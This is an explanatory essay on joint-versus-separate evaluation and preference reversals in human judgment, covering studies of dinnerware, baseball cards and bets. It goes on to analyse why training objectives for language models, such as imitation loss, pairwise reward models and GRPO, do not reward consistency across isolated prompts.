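FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the work. Evidence for the bias is therefore fairly good for imagined outcomes and weaker for experienced ones. The chocolate study matters most for choosing between options, but other researchers still need to replicate it. Hsee and Zhang found the same pattern in another study, in which most people chose a softer noise with a picture of an ugly adult but were happier with a louder noise and a picture of a cute baby.

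### When the wrong attribute decides

Sunstein concludes that neither mode is reliable in general. In separate evaluation, people may overlook something important because they can't evaluate it, while in joint evaluation they may give too much weight to something unimportant because it is easy to compare. Joint judgments can also depend on which options are compared. A business fraud may look minor next to an injury to a child, but serious next to a bounced check.

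Sellers can exploit both joint and separate evaluation. Sunstein suggests that a seller whose customers see only one product should emphasize a good feature they can judge without a comparison, such as a dictionary's intact cover, and describe a weak feature in terms they can't evaluate. If customers will compare products, the seller should emphasize a difference that looks important, whether or not it will affect their lives.

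A reply to Sunstein on the economics blog Marginal Revolution compares a computer screen that has 1.073 billion colors with one that has 16.7 million. The first has about 64 times as many colors, but two extra hours of battery life might matter more. The blogger would still rather have all the information and decide what is important, but admits that this preference may itself be a bias. This is a reasonable defense of joint evaluation for someone who knows which differences matter, but it is less helpful to a shopper who doesn't know how many colors the eye can distinguish.

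The CD changers raise the same problem. Once students knew the range of distortion figures on the market, the changer with less distortion ranked higher in both modes. But the range showed only how each changer compared with others, not whether anyone could hear the difference between 0.003% and 0.01%. If nobody can, the information made the two rankings agree on the wrong product. Agreement between the modes therefore doesn't prove that either ranking is right.

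Sunstein also discusses a harder case, the two candidates for Congress from the hypothetical election. The first would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction, and the second would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. The first beat the second only in joint evaluation. People who see a candidate alone can easily tell that a conviction is bad, but not whether 5,000 jobs is a lot.

Suppose a voter believes the job figures and wants the candidate who will do more for the district. A congressional district has roughly 760,000 residents, so the first candidate would create about one job for every 150 of them, and the second about one for every 760. In separate evaluation, the voter could easily miss how much this difference matters. Distinction bias isn't a good reason to ignore the difference, because the election will determine whether 4,000 people have work, even though most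 residents will never think about the jobs the losing candidate would have created.

A voter outside the experiment has less reason to believe the job figures, because they are forecasts and a single member of Congress has limited control over local employment. The conviction is a matter of record, although its importance depends on the offense. Trespassing at a protest is weaker evidence of dishonesty than petty theft is. If the forecasts are unreliable, joint evaluation has the fault that Sunstein describes, because 5,000 is so obviously more than 1,000 that the difference may decide the vote. The joint ranking is probably better if the figures are reliable, but the voter can't tell whether they are reliable by comparing them.

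Sunstein argues that the right approach depends on the goal, such as making consumers better off, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. He thinks that what he calls global evaluation would be much better in the right circumstances but is often not feasible. For a jury, this would presumably mean comparing a case with the whole range of cases, instead of judging it alone or beside just one other case. That would remove the influence of a single, perhaps unusual, comparison.

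### When the rejected option creates the appeal

*Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison* (Jian, 2025) argues that such distortions are also a problem for the theory of rational choice. In the standard theory, a person's preferences are based on comparisons between options. If those comparisons are consistent, they produce a ranking, and the rational choice is the option at the top.

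Jian imagines a man called Chad who must choose between his marriage and a new relationship. When he thinks about each alone, he cherishes the marriage and isn't attracted to the new relationship. When he compares them, he prefers the new one because it seems charmingly quirky next to his uneventful marriage. He ends the marriage, and the new relationship then loses its appeal because he no longer has the marriage to compare it with.

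The cause is a contrast effect, in which one thing changes how people judge another. In a second example, a snob thinks a Jaguar is expensive enough to be a status symbol only because he is comparing it with a very cheap Kia. Consistent preferences can be distorted in this way too. If Chad's third option is to lose both partners, he can rank the relationship first, the marriage second and being alone last, without any circular preferences. But his ranking depends on a distorted view of the relationship, and acting on that ranking removes the contrast that made the relationship attractive.

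Jian considers the reply that Chad's choice was rational given how things looked to him at the time, and that he can still see the relationship favorably by remembering his marriage. Jian answers that a choice can be rational in this sense and still be poorly justified. Rational people are also supposed to judge their situation by what they can still affect, so Chad shouldn't need an option he has given up to make his present one look good.

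The other reply is that only undistorted comparisons should count. Jian objects that a theory of rationality is supposed to tell people what makes sense given their actual attitudes, not the attitudes they would have if they judged more accurately. Jian still thinks this problem is more likely to be solved than the failure of consistency rules to exclude distorted comparisons like Chad's.

The best answer develops this second reply. Jian's argument assumes that Chad doesn't know how he will feel after choosing. If he did, he could compare staying in a marriage he will keep cherishing with starting a relationship he will soon stop enjoying, and he would probably stay. Jian accepts this and limits the argument to people who lack that knowledge. So Chad needs a comparison that includes life after the choice, and thinking about each option alone is one way to learn what that would be like. The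 argument is a good reason not to take a comparison at face value, but it doesn't show that people should avoid comparing.

Separate evaluation also has problems that Chad's case leaves out. To rank options from separate judgments, a person must express those judgments on a common scale, as Jian acknowledges. This can go badly wrong, as when people rated 9 as larger than 221. Separate judgments can also involve contrasts. Hsee's students judged the ice cream against its cup, and seeing the other serving corrected the mistake. Jian claims only that separate evaluation avoids contrast with the rejected option, which is true but doesn't make it more accurate overall.

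### Two questions to ask

A person with two conflicting rankings can ask which attributes matter for the purpose of the decision. She can also ask whether people will experience the chosen option alone or beside the alternatives, because a difference that is obvious side by side may not be noticeable when they have only one option in front of them.

Hsee and Zhang give the example of a college admissions officer who wants the students with the most academic potential. How the officer will feel about each student is irrelevant, so he should compare all the applicants. The employers in Bohnet's study were in the same position, because their pay depended on correct answers. If comparison draws attention to an attribute that doesn't predict success, the remedy is to leave it out and compare the applicants again.

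For things that people buy to enjoy, the second question matters more. Someone choosing a dress for a party should compare dresses, because the guests will compare hers with others. Hsee and Zhang also describe a man who compared two sets of speakers in a soundproof room and bought the ugly pair because it sounded slightly better. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, but he saw the speakers every day, and he eventually moved them to the basement. They suggest putting the two sets in different rooms. The buyer would listen to one, write down his impression and go for a cup of tea before hearing the other.

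Which mode is the better guide can depend on what the chooser wants. Sunstein describes a study in which people considered donating to a program to detect skin cancer in farm workers or a fund to protect dolphin breeding grounds. In separate evaluation, they expected more satisfaction from helping the dolphins and would give about the same amount to each. In joint evaluation, they expected much more satisfaction from the cancer program and would give it far more. A donor will probably remember her gift without comparing it to the alternative, so if she mainly wants to feel good about it, she has some reason to choose the dolphins. If she wants to do as much good as possible, her own satisfaction is a poor guide in either mode, and she should compare what her money would achieve in each cause.

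## Why does the inconsistency survive?

Some reversals look like mistakes, yet experienced buyers and sellers still make them. A possible explanation is that people correct an inconsistency only when they can see it and would lose money or something else they care about by keeping it. In a joint-separate reversal, the ranking a person gives when she sees two options together conflicts with the ranking implied by her judgments of each one alone. She can see the conflict only when she has both rankings in front of her.

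This hypothesis could be wrong. It predicts that neither high stakes nor long practice will remove a reversal if people never see their two answers together. It also predicts that pointing out the conflict will change little if the conflict has no consequences. The evidence supports the first prediction better than the second. The same argument could apply to a trained model, which learns only from the errors that its training exposes.

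### A trading cycle with dinnerware

The average prices in Hsee's dinnerware study show how much a reversal could cost someone in principle. Suppose Clara owns the larger set, with its nine broken pieces, and values dinnerware at exactly those averages. A trader owns the smaller set. He first offers to buy Clara's set without showing her his own. Later, he offers to sell her the smaller set. Finally, he shows her both sets and offers to swap them for a fee.

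| Trade | What Clara owns afterwards | Change in her money | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the larger set, seen alone | No set | +$23.25 | +$23.25 |
| Buys the smaller set, seen alone | Smaller set | −$32.69 | −$9.44 |
| Swaps, with both sets in view | Larger set | −$2.33 | −$11.77 |

The fee is $2.33 because students who saw both sets valued the larger one at $32.03 and the smaller one at $29.70. Clara ends up with the dinnerware she started with and $11.77 less, and the trader can begin again. After three rounds she would have lost $35.31, which is more than the larger set is worth to her even when she sees both.

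About 80% of the loss comes from the first two trades, so most of it would remain even if Clara saw both sets and didn't care which she had. She would have no reason to refuse a free swap, and at Hsee's prices she would still lose $9.44 a round. The replication by Vonasch and colleagues found almost no difference between the sets in joint evaluation.

The cycle depends on three assumptions, one of which is that Clara would sell a set for the same price she would pay for it. Hsee asked students only what they would pay, and owners usually ask for more than that. The trader collects $35.02 from Clara in the second and third trades, so he makes a profit as long as she sells him the larger set for less than that, which is 51% above her buying price. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports an experiment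 with bets in which students' first selling prices averaged 37% above their buying prices for a risky bet and 20% above for a safer one. If Clara's selling price were 37% above her buying price, the trader would make only about $3 a round.

The cycle also assumes that one person shows the pattern found in the group. No student in Hsee's study gave all four prices, because some students saw only one set and others saw both.

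The last assumption, that Clara forgets each trade before the next one, is the hardest to satisfy. When the trader offers her the smaller set for $32.69, she has already sold him the same 24 pieces, and more, for $23.25. If she remembers this, she is no longer judging the smaller set alone, and she will probably refuse.

Even in the final trade, Clara sees both sets but not both of her earlier prices. She correctly ranks the larger set higher, but doesn't find out that her earlier prices implied the opposite. People who evaluate options jointly make a new judgment, but they don't necessarily learn what was wrong with their old ones.

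Few people ever meet such a trader. Loomes and colleagues argue that in ordinary life, obvious money pumps are found mostly in confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, than by making their preferences consistent. Clara could stay safe all her life by following such rules, without ever correcting her prices.

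### Baseball cards and experienced traders

In *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, List (2002) tested the less-is-better effect in a real market by auctioning baseball cards. One bundle contained several desirable cards, and a larger bundle contained the same cards plus some less desirable ones. According to WonderHowTo's *Today's Tidbit*, one group saw and bid on both bundles, and two other groups each saw and bid on only one. People who saw both bid more for the larger bundle, but among those who saw only one, bids were higher for the smaller bundle.

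Loomes and colleagues report that List found the effect among professional dealers, so it isn't limited to students answering hypothetical questions or to ordinary collectors. Hsee had expected expertise to weaken the effect. The dealers' expertise may have done so, but it did not eliminate the effect.

Trading experience does seem to reduce a different inconsistency, the gap between what people ask for something they own and what they would pay for it. The 2022 review *Testing the Hayek hypothesis* describes another experiment by List, in which people at sports memorabilia conventions filled in a survey and received in return either a ticket stub from a famous baseball game or a certificate commemorating a player's achievement. After about five minutes, List offered each person the chance to swap.

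He handed out the items at random. If owning an item doesn't affect how much people like it, the percentages of ticket owners and certificate owners who swap should add up to 100%. For example, if 60% of people prefer the certificate, 60% of ticket owners should swap and 40% of certificate owners should. The two percentages actually added up to 68%, so people tended to keep whatever they received. Loomes and colleagues report that in List's research on the sports card market, the related gap between selling and buying prices was smallest among the most experienced traders.

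The survival hypothesis could explain why experience reduces the gap between buying and selling prices but doesn't remove the less-is-better effect. A dealer buys and sells the same kinds of cards, so he regularly sees both prices. If he refuses to sell a card for much more than he would pay to replace it, he loses a profit he can easily calculate. When he bids on a bundle, he learns whether he won and what the winner paid. He doesn't learn what he would have bid if the seller had left out the ordinary cards, so even with his own money at stake, he has no second bid to compare with the first.

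List's results don't prove this explanation. Dealers may have more practice with single cards than with mixed bundles. If so, enough practice with bundles might remove the effect.

### Making people face the contradiction

Researchers have tested what happens when people are confronted with their own conflicting judgments, but mainly with an older kind of reversal, in which people choose a safer bet but put a higher price on a riskier one. The results are only indirect evidence about joint-separate reversals, because the bet studies change the question people answer as well as the options they see.

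Loomes and colleagues review several of these experiments. When participants' choices and prices conflicted, Chu and Chu (1990) made them go through a cycle of trades that lost them money. When the same bets came up again, participants soon learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also gave such answers for new pairs of bets, so they had learned more than which answers to give for the original ones.

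Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the lesson carried over even to hypothetical choices where no one could lose money, including some that offered a chance of an experience in nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly responded by putting lower prices on the riskier options.

This makes it less clear what people had learned. They may have started checking their answers for conflicts, or they may only have learned not to put such high prices on unlikely prizes. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found some support for the second possibility. After people went through a money pump, they also tended to put lower prices on other low-probability lotteries that were not paired with a safer bet. A rule about unlikely prizes would not help someone price dinnerware or judge a job candidate.

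The 2007 experiment also raises a problem for the hypothesis. In one version, Cherry and Shogren taught people about money pumps through hypothetical examples. The participants lost nothing, but their answers became more consistent. People therefore don't need to suffer a real loss to become more consistent, at least when someone explains how the inconsistency could lead to one. Three of the 11 people whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed also changed an answer after hearing about a money pump.

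Showing people the conflict may not be enough to resolve it. When McKenzie and colleagues showed people that they had rated the same ground beef differently under two labels, only about a third of them changed a rating. Nobody suggested that they could lose anything by being inconsistent. The study compared descriptions of a single product, so the comparison with bets is rough, but it suggests that people need a reason to care about being consistent.

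People can still learn from real losses. *Managing Bidder Learning in Retail Auctions* analyzes auctions where all the winners pay the same price, so someone who bids too much may still pay a reasonable price if the other bids are low. Bidders who actually overpaid later made fewer excessive bids than those whose excessive bids had cost them nothing. This is the clearest sign that the cost of a mistake matters, although the mistake here was bidding too much for one item, not ranking two items inconsistently.

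The second half of the hypothesis is therefore too strong. People correct an inconsistency when they see both answers and have some reason to think the conflict matters. Losing money gives them a reason, but an explanation can too.

### Practice without a meeting

If people must see the conflict before a reversal goes away, ordinary practice shouldn't remove it, even with money at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tested their bets in a Las Vegas casino. Although the patrons were familiar with gambling, they used different strategies when they chose between bets and when they priced them, as students had in the earlier experiments.

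Loomes and colleagues tested the effect of practice more directly, again with the reversal between choosing and pricing. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven and had them trade two bets. The riskier bet offered a 19% chance of winning £18, and the safer one an 81% chance of £4. Each student took part in separate six-round auctions for buying and selling each bet. After each round, students learned the market price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose between the bets. The researchers then picked one round or the final choice at random and carried it out for real money.

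In an auction like this, only some mistakes lose money. Suppose a student thinks a bet is worth £3 but bids £4.50. If the market price is £5, she doesn't buy the bet and loses nothing. If it is £2.50, she buys the bet for less than she thinks it is worth, as she would have if she had bid £3. She overpays only if the price is between £3 and £4.50. Loomes and colleagues therefore expected that if people in markets learn from mistakes that lose them money, inconsistencies would disappear from market prices but could survive in some individuals' bids.

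Their results for the gap between selling and buying prices fit this prediction. For the riskier bet, students' average selling price was £1.46 above their average buying price in the first round, but only £0.53 above it in the sixth. In the market prices, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The reversals were more persistent, as the table shows.

| Prices used to find reversals | Chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher |
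|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling prices, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying prices, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying prices, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

With selling prices, the usual kind of reversal became a little less common, but the opposite kind became more common, so the total rose from 59 to 61. With buying prices, the total rose from 49 to 53. Market prices had stabilized by the sixth round, which suggests that people had enough time to learn.

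The survival hypothesis predicts this result. Students learned from the auctions how other people's bids had affected the price, but not whether their own price for one bet was consistent with their choice between the two. Loomes and colleagues similarly argue that trading would not show people that they had priced the riskier bet too high relative to the safer one.

They also suggest that the gap between buying and selling prices may have shrunk because some students started out by haggling, asking too much as sellers and offering too little as buyers, and stopped when they understood the auction. This explanation doesn't require two conflicting answers to be brought together. So although the experiment supports the claim that practice alone isn't enough, it can't show that bringing the answers together is what's missing.

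In an earlier experiment by Cox and Grether (1996), reversals became less lopsided and somewhat less frequent over repeated auctions, which seems to contradict this result. But the second-lowest asking price set the market price in their selling auctions, and participants tended to move their own prices toward earlier market prices. This would lower prices most for the riskier bet, where there is more room for disagreement about its value. Reversals would then become rarer because people were copying a low price, even if no one noticed a conflict between their choices and prices. Loomes and colleagues reduced this problem by using the middle price in each group as the market price.

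### How sellers profit from the display

A shop can benefit from the difference between joint and separate evaluation without running a cycle of trades, just by choosing which products customers see together. In six experiments, which Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* summarizes, Hsee and Leclerc (1998) found that products people consider better than average are more attractive when shown separately, while those they consider worse than average are more attractive when shown together.

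As with the less-is-better effect, people judge a product they see alone against others of its kind, which helps a good coffeemaker and hurts a poor one. People who see two products compare them mainly with each other, so they notice each one's advantages and shortcomings. Hsee gives the example of an employee whose company offers to pay for a vacation. She would probably be happy with a trip to either Paris or Hawaii. If she has to choose between them, she may notice that Paris has no Waikiki Beach and Hawaii has no Eiffel Tower, and like both trips less.

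This shifts the appeal of both products without reversing their ranking, but it directly affects sales. Hsee and Leclerc suggest that a luxury car dealer should carry only one make, while a dealer in cheaper cars should carry several. A company with two new digital cameras should launch them separately if both are better than average, and together if both are worse.

Customers learn little about this inconsistency when they are shown products one at a time. Someone who buys a good camera that she saw alone is unlikely to discover that she would have been less keen on it beside another. The camera works well, and she will probably use it without comparing it to another.

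The seller can learn more easily than his customers, because he can try both displays and compare his sales. He earns more by noticing the difference, but he has no reason to explain it to his customers. The retail auction study suggests a reason not to, since bidders who had overpaid later made fewer bids of any kind.

Sellers can also respond to the less-is-better effect by changing the product. Hsee imagines one box of 24 fine chocolates and another with the same chocolates plus 16 cheap candies. He expects the first to make a better impression when customers see only one box, which gives a manufacturer a reason to leave the candies out. At the average prices in the dinnerware study, a store that showed customers only one set could charge $9.44 more by throwing away all the cups and saucers, including the seven intact ones. This would be a sensible response to its customers, but it wouldn't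 make them more consistent.

Competition could reduce the inconsistency, because some sellers gain from a comparison. The vendor with 8 ounces of ice cream in a large cup would benefit from setting up next to the one with 7 ounces in a small cup. Leclerc notes that the internet has made it much easier to compare products. This may make reversals less common in practice, but shoppers who rank products correctly on a comparison site could still get the ranking wrong the next time they see one product alone.

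Professional traders don't remove the inconsistency either. They could make market prices consistent by buying undervalued bundles, splitting them up and reselling the parts. But as Loomes and colleagues point out, this trading affects ordinary consumers only through prices. A shopper could face consistent prices and still misjudge how much she wants each set of dinnerware.

### Reasonable, cheap or simply unnoticed?

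A rival explanation is that the reversal survives because it isn't a mistake. This is plausible for unfamiliar attributes. An employer who learns from a second candidate how many programs applicants usually write has a good reason to change her salary offers and no reason to regret the first one. The explanation works less well for baseball cards, because dealers already know a lot about what cards are worth and the larger bundle contains everything in the smaller one. If people reversed their rankings only because they were inferring values from unfamiliar options, the effect should have disappeared among dealers.

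The reversal could also survive because people lose too little money from it to bother correcting it. Suppose a store sells either dinnerware set for $28, and shoppers value the sets as Hsee's students did. A shopper who sees only the larger set will value it at $23.25 and leave. If she had seen both, she would have valued it at $32.03, so by that standard she has missed a bargain worth about $4. A shopper who sees only the smaller set will buy it, and even if she later sees both, she will still value it at $29.70, which is more than she paid. Neither shopper has lost enough to justify a trip to another store to compare sets.

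Low stakes probably explain much of the inconsistency in everyday shopping, and this explanation is partly compatible with the survival hypothesis. The two differ in what they predict when the stakes are high but people still judge each option alone. If low stakes were the whole explanation, the reversal should then disappear. The dealers' bids are some evidence against low stakes as the whole explanation, because trading cards is their business, but the evidence is weak because one bundle may not have mattered much to a dealer's income.

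For the inconsistency to be corrected, the person making the judgment also has to bear its consequences. In the punitive damages experiment, the median award for fraud was $4.5 million lower when people also saw the case of the injured child. A difference that large would matter a great deal to a real defendant, but jurors don't pay the award, and a jury that hears one case never finds out what it would have awarded after hearing both.

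The inconsistency also survives in surveys that governments use to value parks, wildlife or clean water. One common survey method shows people several goods together, while another shows them one good alone. Alevy, List and Adamowicz (2010) found in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?* that the values people state depend on the method. Respondents normally answer only one version, so they can't tell that the other would have produced a different value, and they have no incentive to find out because they don't have to pay the amount they name.

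## What does it predict for models trained mostly on isolated prompts?

Much of a language model's training consists of isolated prompts, which the model answers without access to its answers to other prompts. This is like the position of a survey respondent who answers only one version of a question. If people correct an inconsistency only when they see both answers and have some reason to care about the conflict, this kind of training should do little to remove a joint-separate reversal.

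That would explain why a reversal lasts, but not where it comes from. A model could copy it from the human answers in its training data. It could also, like people, have trouble telling whether a value is good without a comparison.

### A loss with no term for consistency

In the simplest kind of training, a model learns to predict answers that people have written. Let x₁ to x_N be the prompts and y₁ to y_N the recorded answers. If θ stands for the model's internal settings, the training loss is

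L(θ) = (1/N) × [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)], where ℓᵢ(θ) = −ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ).

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) is the probability that the model gives the recorded answer to prompt i. Each term in the sum depends on the model's answer to only one prompt, so no term rewards consistency across prompts.

In the hiring study, students offered candidate S a higher salary when they evaluated the candidates separately, but offered candidate J more when they evaluated them together. Suppose a model is trained on these offers, with one prompt about J, another about S, and a third about both. Its loss falls as its answer to each prompt gets closer to what the students said, so a model that reproduces all the offers has a lower loss than one that changes some of them to make the rankings agree.

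Prompts still affect each other indirectly, because training on one changes the parameters the model uses for all of them. A model might store a single estimate of each candidate's worth and use it in every answer, which would make its answers consistent. But prompts that describe two candidates are easy to distinguish from prompts that describe one, so the model can also learn to treat them differently. Shared parameters often fail to produce consistency even in simpler cases. *RankAlign* (2025) lists earlier research in which models changed their answers when researchers reworded a question or reordered the options, and even contradicted their own earlier responses when asked to judge them.

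A model can also learn consistency from its training data. A reviewer who compares two cameras and then discusses each one will usually make the parts of the review agree, and a model that learns to predict the end of the review from the beginning can learn this agreement. But most judgments of a single option appear in a different document from the comparisons that would contradict them.

To link the prompts, a developer could add a penalty such as λ × (a − b)². Here a is the probability that the model chooses J from the pair, b is the probability that it rates J above S when it rates each in an isolated prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ordinary training has no such penalty, which is equivalent to λ = 0.

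### What consistency would cost

Suppose, as an invented example, that 75% of human answers to a joint prompt favor J, while separate ratings favor S. The neighbor dispute produced a similar pattern.

Let q be the probability that the model chooses J when it answers the joint prompt. Its average loss on that prompt, measured in units of the natural logarithm called nats, is

−0.75 × ln q − 0.25 × ln(1 − q).

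This is lowest when q matches the human share:

- At q = 0.75, the loss is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.562 nats.
- At q = 0.50, the loss is 0.75 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.693 nats.

A model that has to follow the separate ranking can't favor J, so q can be at most 0.50. The loss rises as q falls below 0.75, so the lowest loss such a model can reach is 0.693 nats. Its loss per joint prompt is therefore at least 0.13 nats higher than that of a model that imitates people in both modes. If it favored S more clearly, with q at 0.40, the difference would be about 0.25 nats.

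With a difference of 0.13 nats per answer, a set of 100 answers in which 75 favor J is about 480,000 times more probable under the imitating model than under the one with q at 0.50. However, if only one training prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, the difference adds just 0.000013 nats to the average loss. A small model might therefore never learn to answer the joint prompts differently. A larger one with more training probably would, so better prediction could make a model less consistent.

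The model could also become consistent by keeping the joint ranking and changing its separate ratings, but its loss on the separate prompts would then rise. It can be consistent and match people in both modes only if people's joint and separate rankings already agree.

Imitation also combines the answers of different people. In the hiring study, the two rankings came from different students, but if a model were trained on all their answers, the same model would give both rankings. It would also be easier to exploit than Clara, the imaginary owner of the dinnerware, because it would receive each offer in an isolated prompt, with no record of the earlier trades.

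### Reward models learn from pairs

Developers usually go beyond imitation. Many train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and then use the scores to train the language model. The reward model's training data often come from people or other models that read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. This is joint evaluation, which seems to contradict the idea that training rarely involves comparisons.

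The usual method assumes that the probability of preferring response a to response b, given prompt x, is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))),

where r(x, a) is the reward model's score for response a. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. The loss for each pair is

−ln P(preferred response beats the other).

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for training reward models on pairs.

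The annotator reads both responses together, but the reward model scores each one separately. If 75% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the loss is lowest when A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Training therefore teaches the model to reproduce a joint-evaluation ranking in its separate scores. A reward model of this kind can't reverse its ranking of two responses to the same prompt, because it gives each response only one score.

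Bradley-Terry reward modeling assumes that each response has a fixed value. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe an annotator who adds a personal bias to the true value of each response and picks the one with the higher total. The bias depends on the annotator, the prompt and the response, but not on the other response in the pair. A joint-separate reversal violates this assumption because comparing responses changes how much some attributes count. The scores can then match what annotators prefer in joint evaluation, but not how they would have judged each response alone.

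Comparisons within a prompt also leave the scores for different prompts unconnected. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the loss, which depends only on the differences between those scores. Sun and colleagues note that researchers usually compare only responses to the same prompt, though the theory doesn't require it. They argue for comparing responses to different prompts as well. Such responses tend to differ more in quality, which makes it easier for annotators to pick the better one.

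Even those comparisons might not reveal a reversal. An annotator might compare an offer of $27,000 to candidate J with an offer of $33,000 to candidate S, each written in reply to its own prompt, and both could be sensible answers. To notice a problem, the annotator would have to check whether the offers are consistent with each other or with what the model says when it compares the candidates. Annotators normally judge only which response is better.

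Other reward models learn from ratings. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) trained one by minimizing the squared difference between its score for a response and that response's rating, so the loss involved no comparison between responses.

The ratings can still come from joint evaluation. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, had GPT-4 rate about 256,000 responses to some 64,000 instructions. They put all four responses to an instruction in one prompt, so that GPT-4 would apply the same standards to each, and asked for ratings on four aspects, such as honesty and helpfulness. They also had GPT-4 give an overall score to each response, using a separate prompt for each one.

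Averaged over four datasets, a reward model that used the joint ratings predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for one that used the separate scores. The gap was larger on one dataset, at 65.2% against 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that seeing the responses together may have helped GPT-4, but rating four specific aspects instead of overall quality may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

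### Comparing several answers to one prompt

Some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying answers and receiving rewards, compares answers directly. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on math problems. For each problem, the model generated 64 answers, and a reward model scored each one. The training procedure then converted the scores into what researchers call advantages:

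advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four answers to the same prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding 5 points to every score would leave the advantages unchanged, because each answer is compared only with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* describes this comparison as "inside each group only."

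*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later used GRPO to train a reasoning model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the method as comparing multiple answers to a single question. The version analyzed in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) draws prompts independently and averages each group of answers separately. The result is again an average over prompts, but each prompt now contributes a group of answers.

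GRPO can be used when the answers are judged separately. In pointwise scoring, the usual setup for open-ended tasks and a baseline in *MatrixReward* (2026), a judge model scores each answer independently and the algorithm compares only the scores. In pairwise scoring, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a version in which a judge compares every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

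The choice between pairwise and pointwise scoring can affect training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam with pairwise verdicts, in which a judge compared each answer with a fixed "anchor" response. The developers also tried pointwise scores, but each group's scores fell within about a quarter of the available range. This would be expected if differences in quality are hard to evaluate without a comparison, though judges may also just avoid the ends of a scale. The developers also had to subtract a length penalty because their reward model preferred longer responses.

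| Training method | What it compares | How the judge evaluates answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model's answer and a recorded answer | There is no judge |
| Reward model trained on pairs | Two responses to the same prompt | Jointly |
| Reward model trained on ratings | A response's score and its rating | Separately or jointly |
| GRPO with pointwise scores | The scores of several answers to the same prompt | Separately |
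| GRPO with pairwise verdicts | Answers to the same prompt, with each other or with an anchor | Jointly |

None of these methods checks whether the model's answer to one prompt agrees with its answer to another. Suppose a developer used GRPO on the three hiring prompts, with a reward for sounding like a sensible employer. GRPO would compare each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The model could learn to give high-reward answers to all three prompts, even if its separate offers for J and S implied a different ranking from its answers to the joint prompt.

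Models do learn from comparisons. Training often compares two answers to the same question, but it rarely compares the values implied by a model's answers to different questions.

### When ratings and rankings disagree

Bansal and colleagues found early evidence that how developers collect judgments matters. They used Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, then a leading model, rated individual responses from 1 to 7. In separate prompts, it compared two responses and either picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the answer changed.

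People did the same tasks for 500 pairs. Thirteen workers gave the ratings and another 13 made the comparisons. Four workers judged each item. To compare the methods, the researchers turned the ratings into rankings, so a response rated 5 ranked above one rated 4.

The two methods disagreed for 58% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's pairs and 59% of the human ones. Most of these disagreements involved a tie, so the conflict between the methods is milder than the percentages suggest.

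| Result for each pair | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same result | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| One method gave a tie and the other a winner | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| The methods picked opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Ties are common with a seven-point scale, especially since GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most responses a 5 or a 6. Among pairs where both methods produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% of the time for people. Random answers would have differed 50% of the time.

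Ratings and choices differ in scale as well as in whether the responses are shown alone or together. Bansal and colleagues partly addressed this by collecting ratings from 1 to 7 for pairs of responses shown together and comparing them with ratings of each response alone. The two sets of ratings disagreed for 58% of 500 pairs, so the change from ratings to choices can't be the whole explanation.

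The study still doesn't establish a joint-separate reversal. Different workers gave the ratings and the choices, and people often disagree about close calls even when they answer the same question. The pairs with conflicting results also tended to have smaller differences in ratings. For a reversal, comparing responses would have to shift preferences consistently toward one kind of response, and Bansal and colleagues aren't clear about which kind. They write in their abstract that people rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when comparing, yet in one of their examples, people chose the denser response in the comparison and gave it the lower rating.

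The disagreement affected which model seemed better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, then measured how often people preferred that response to one from an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated responses separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

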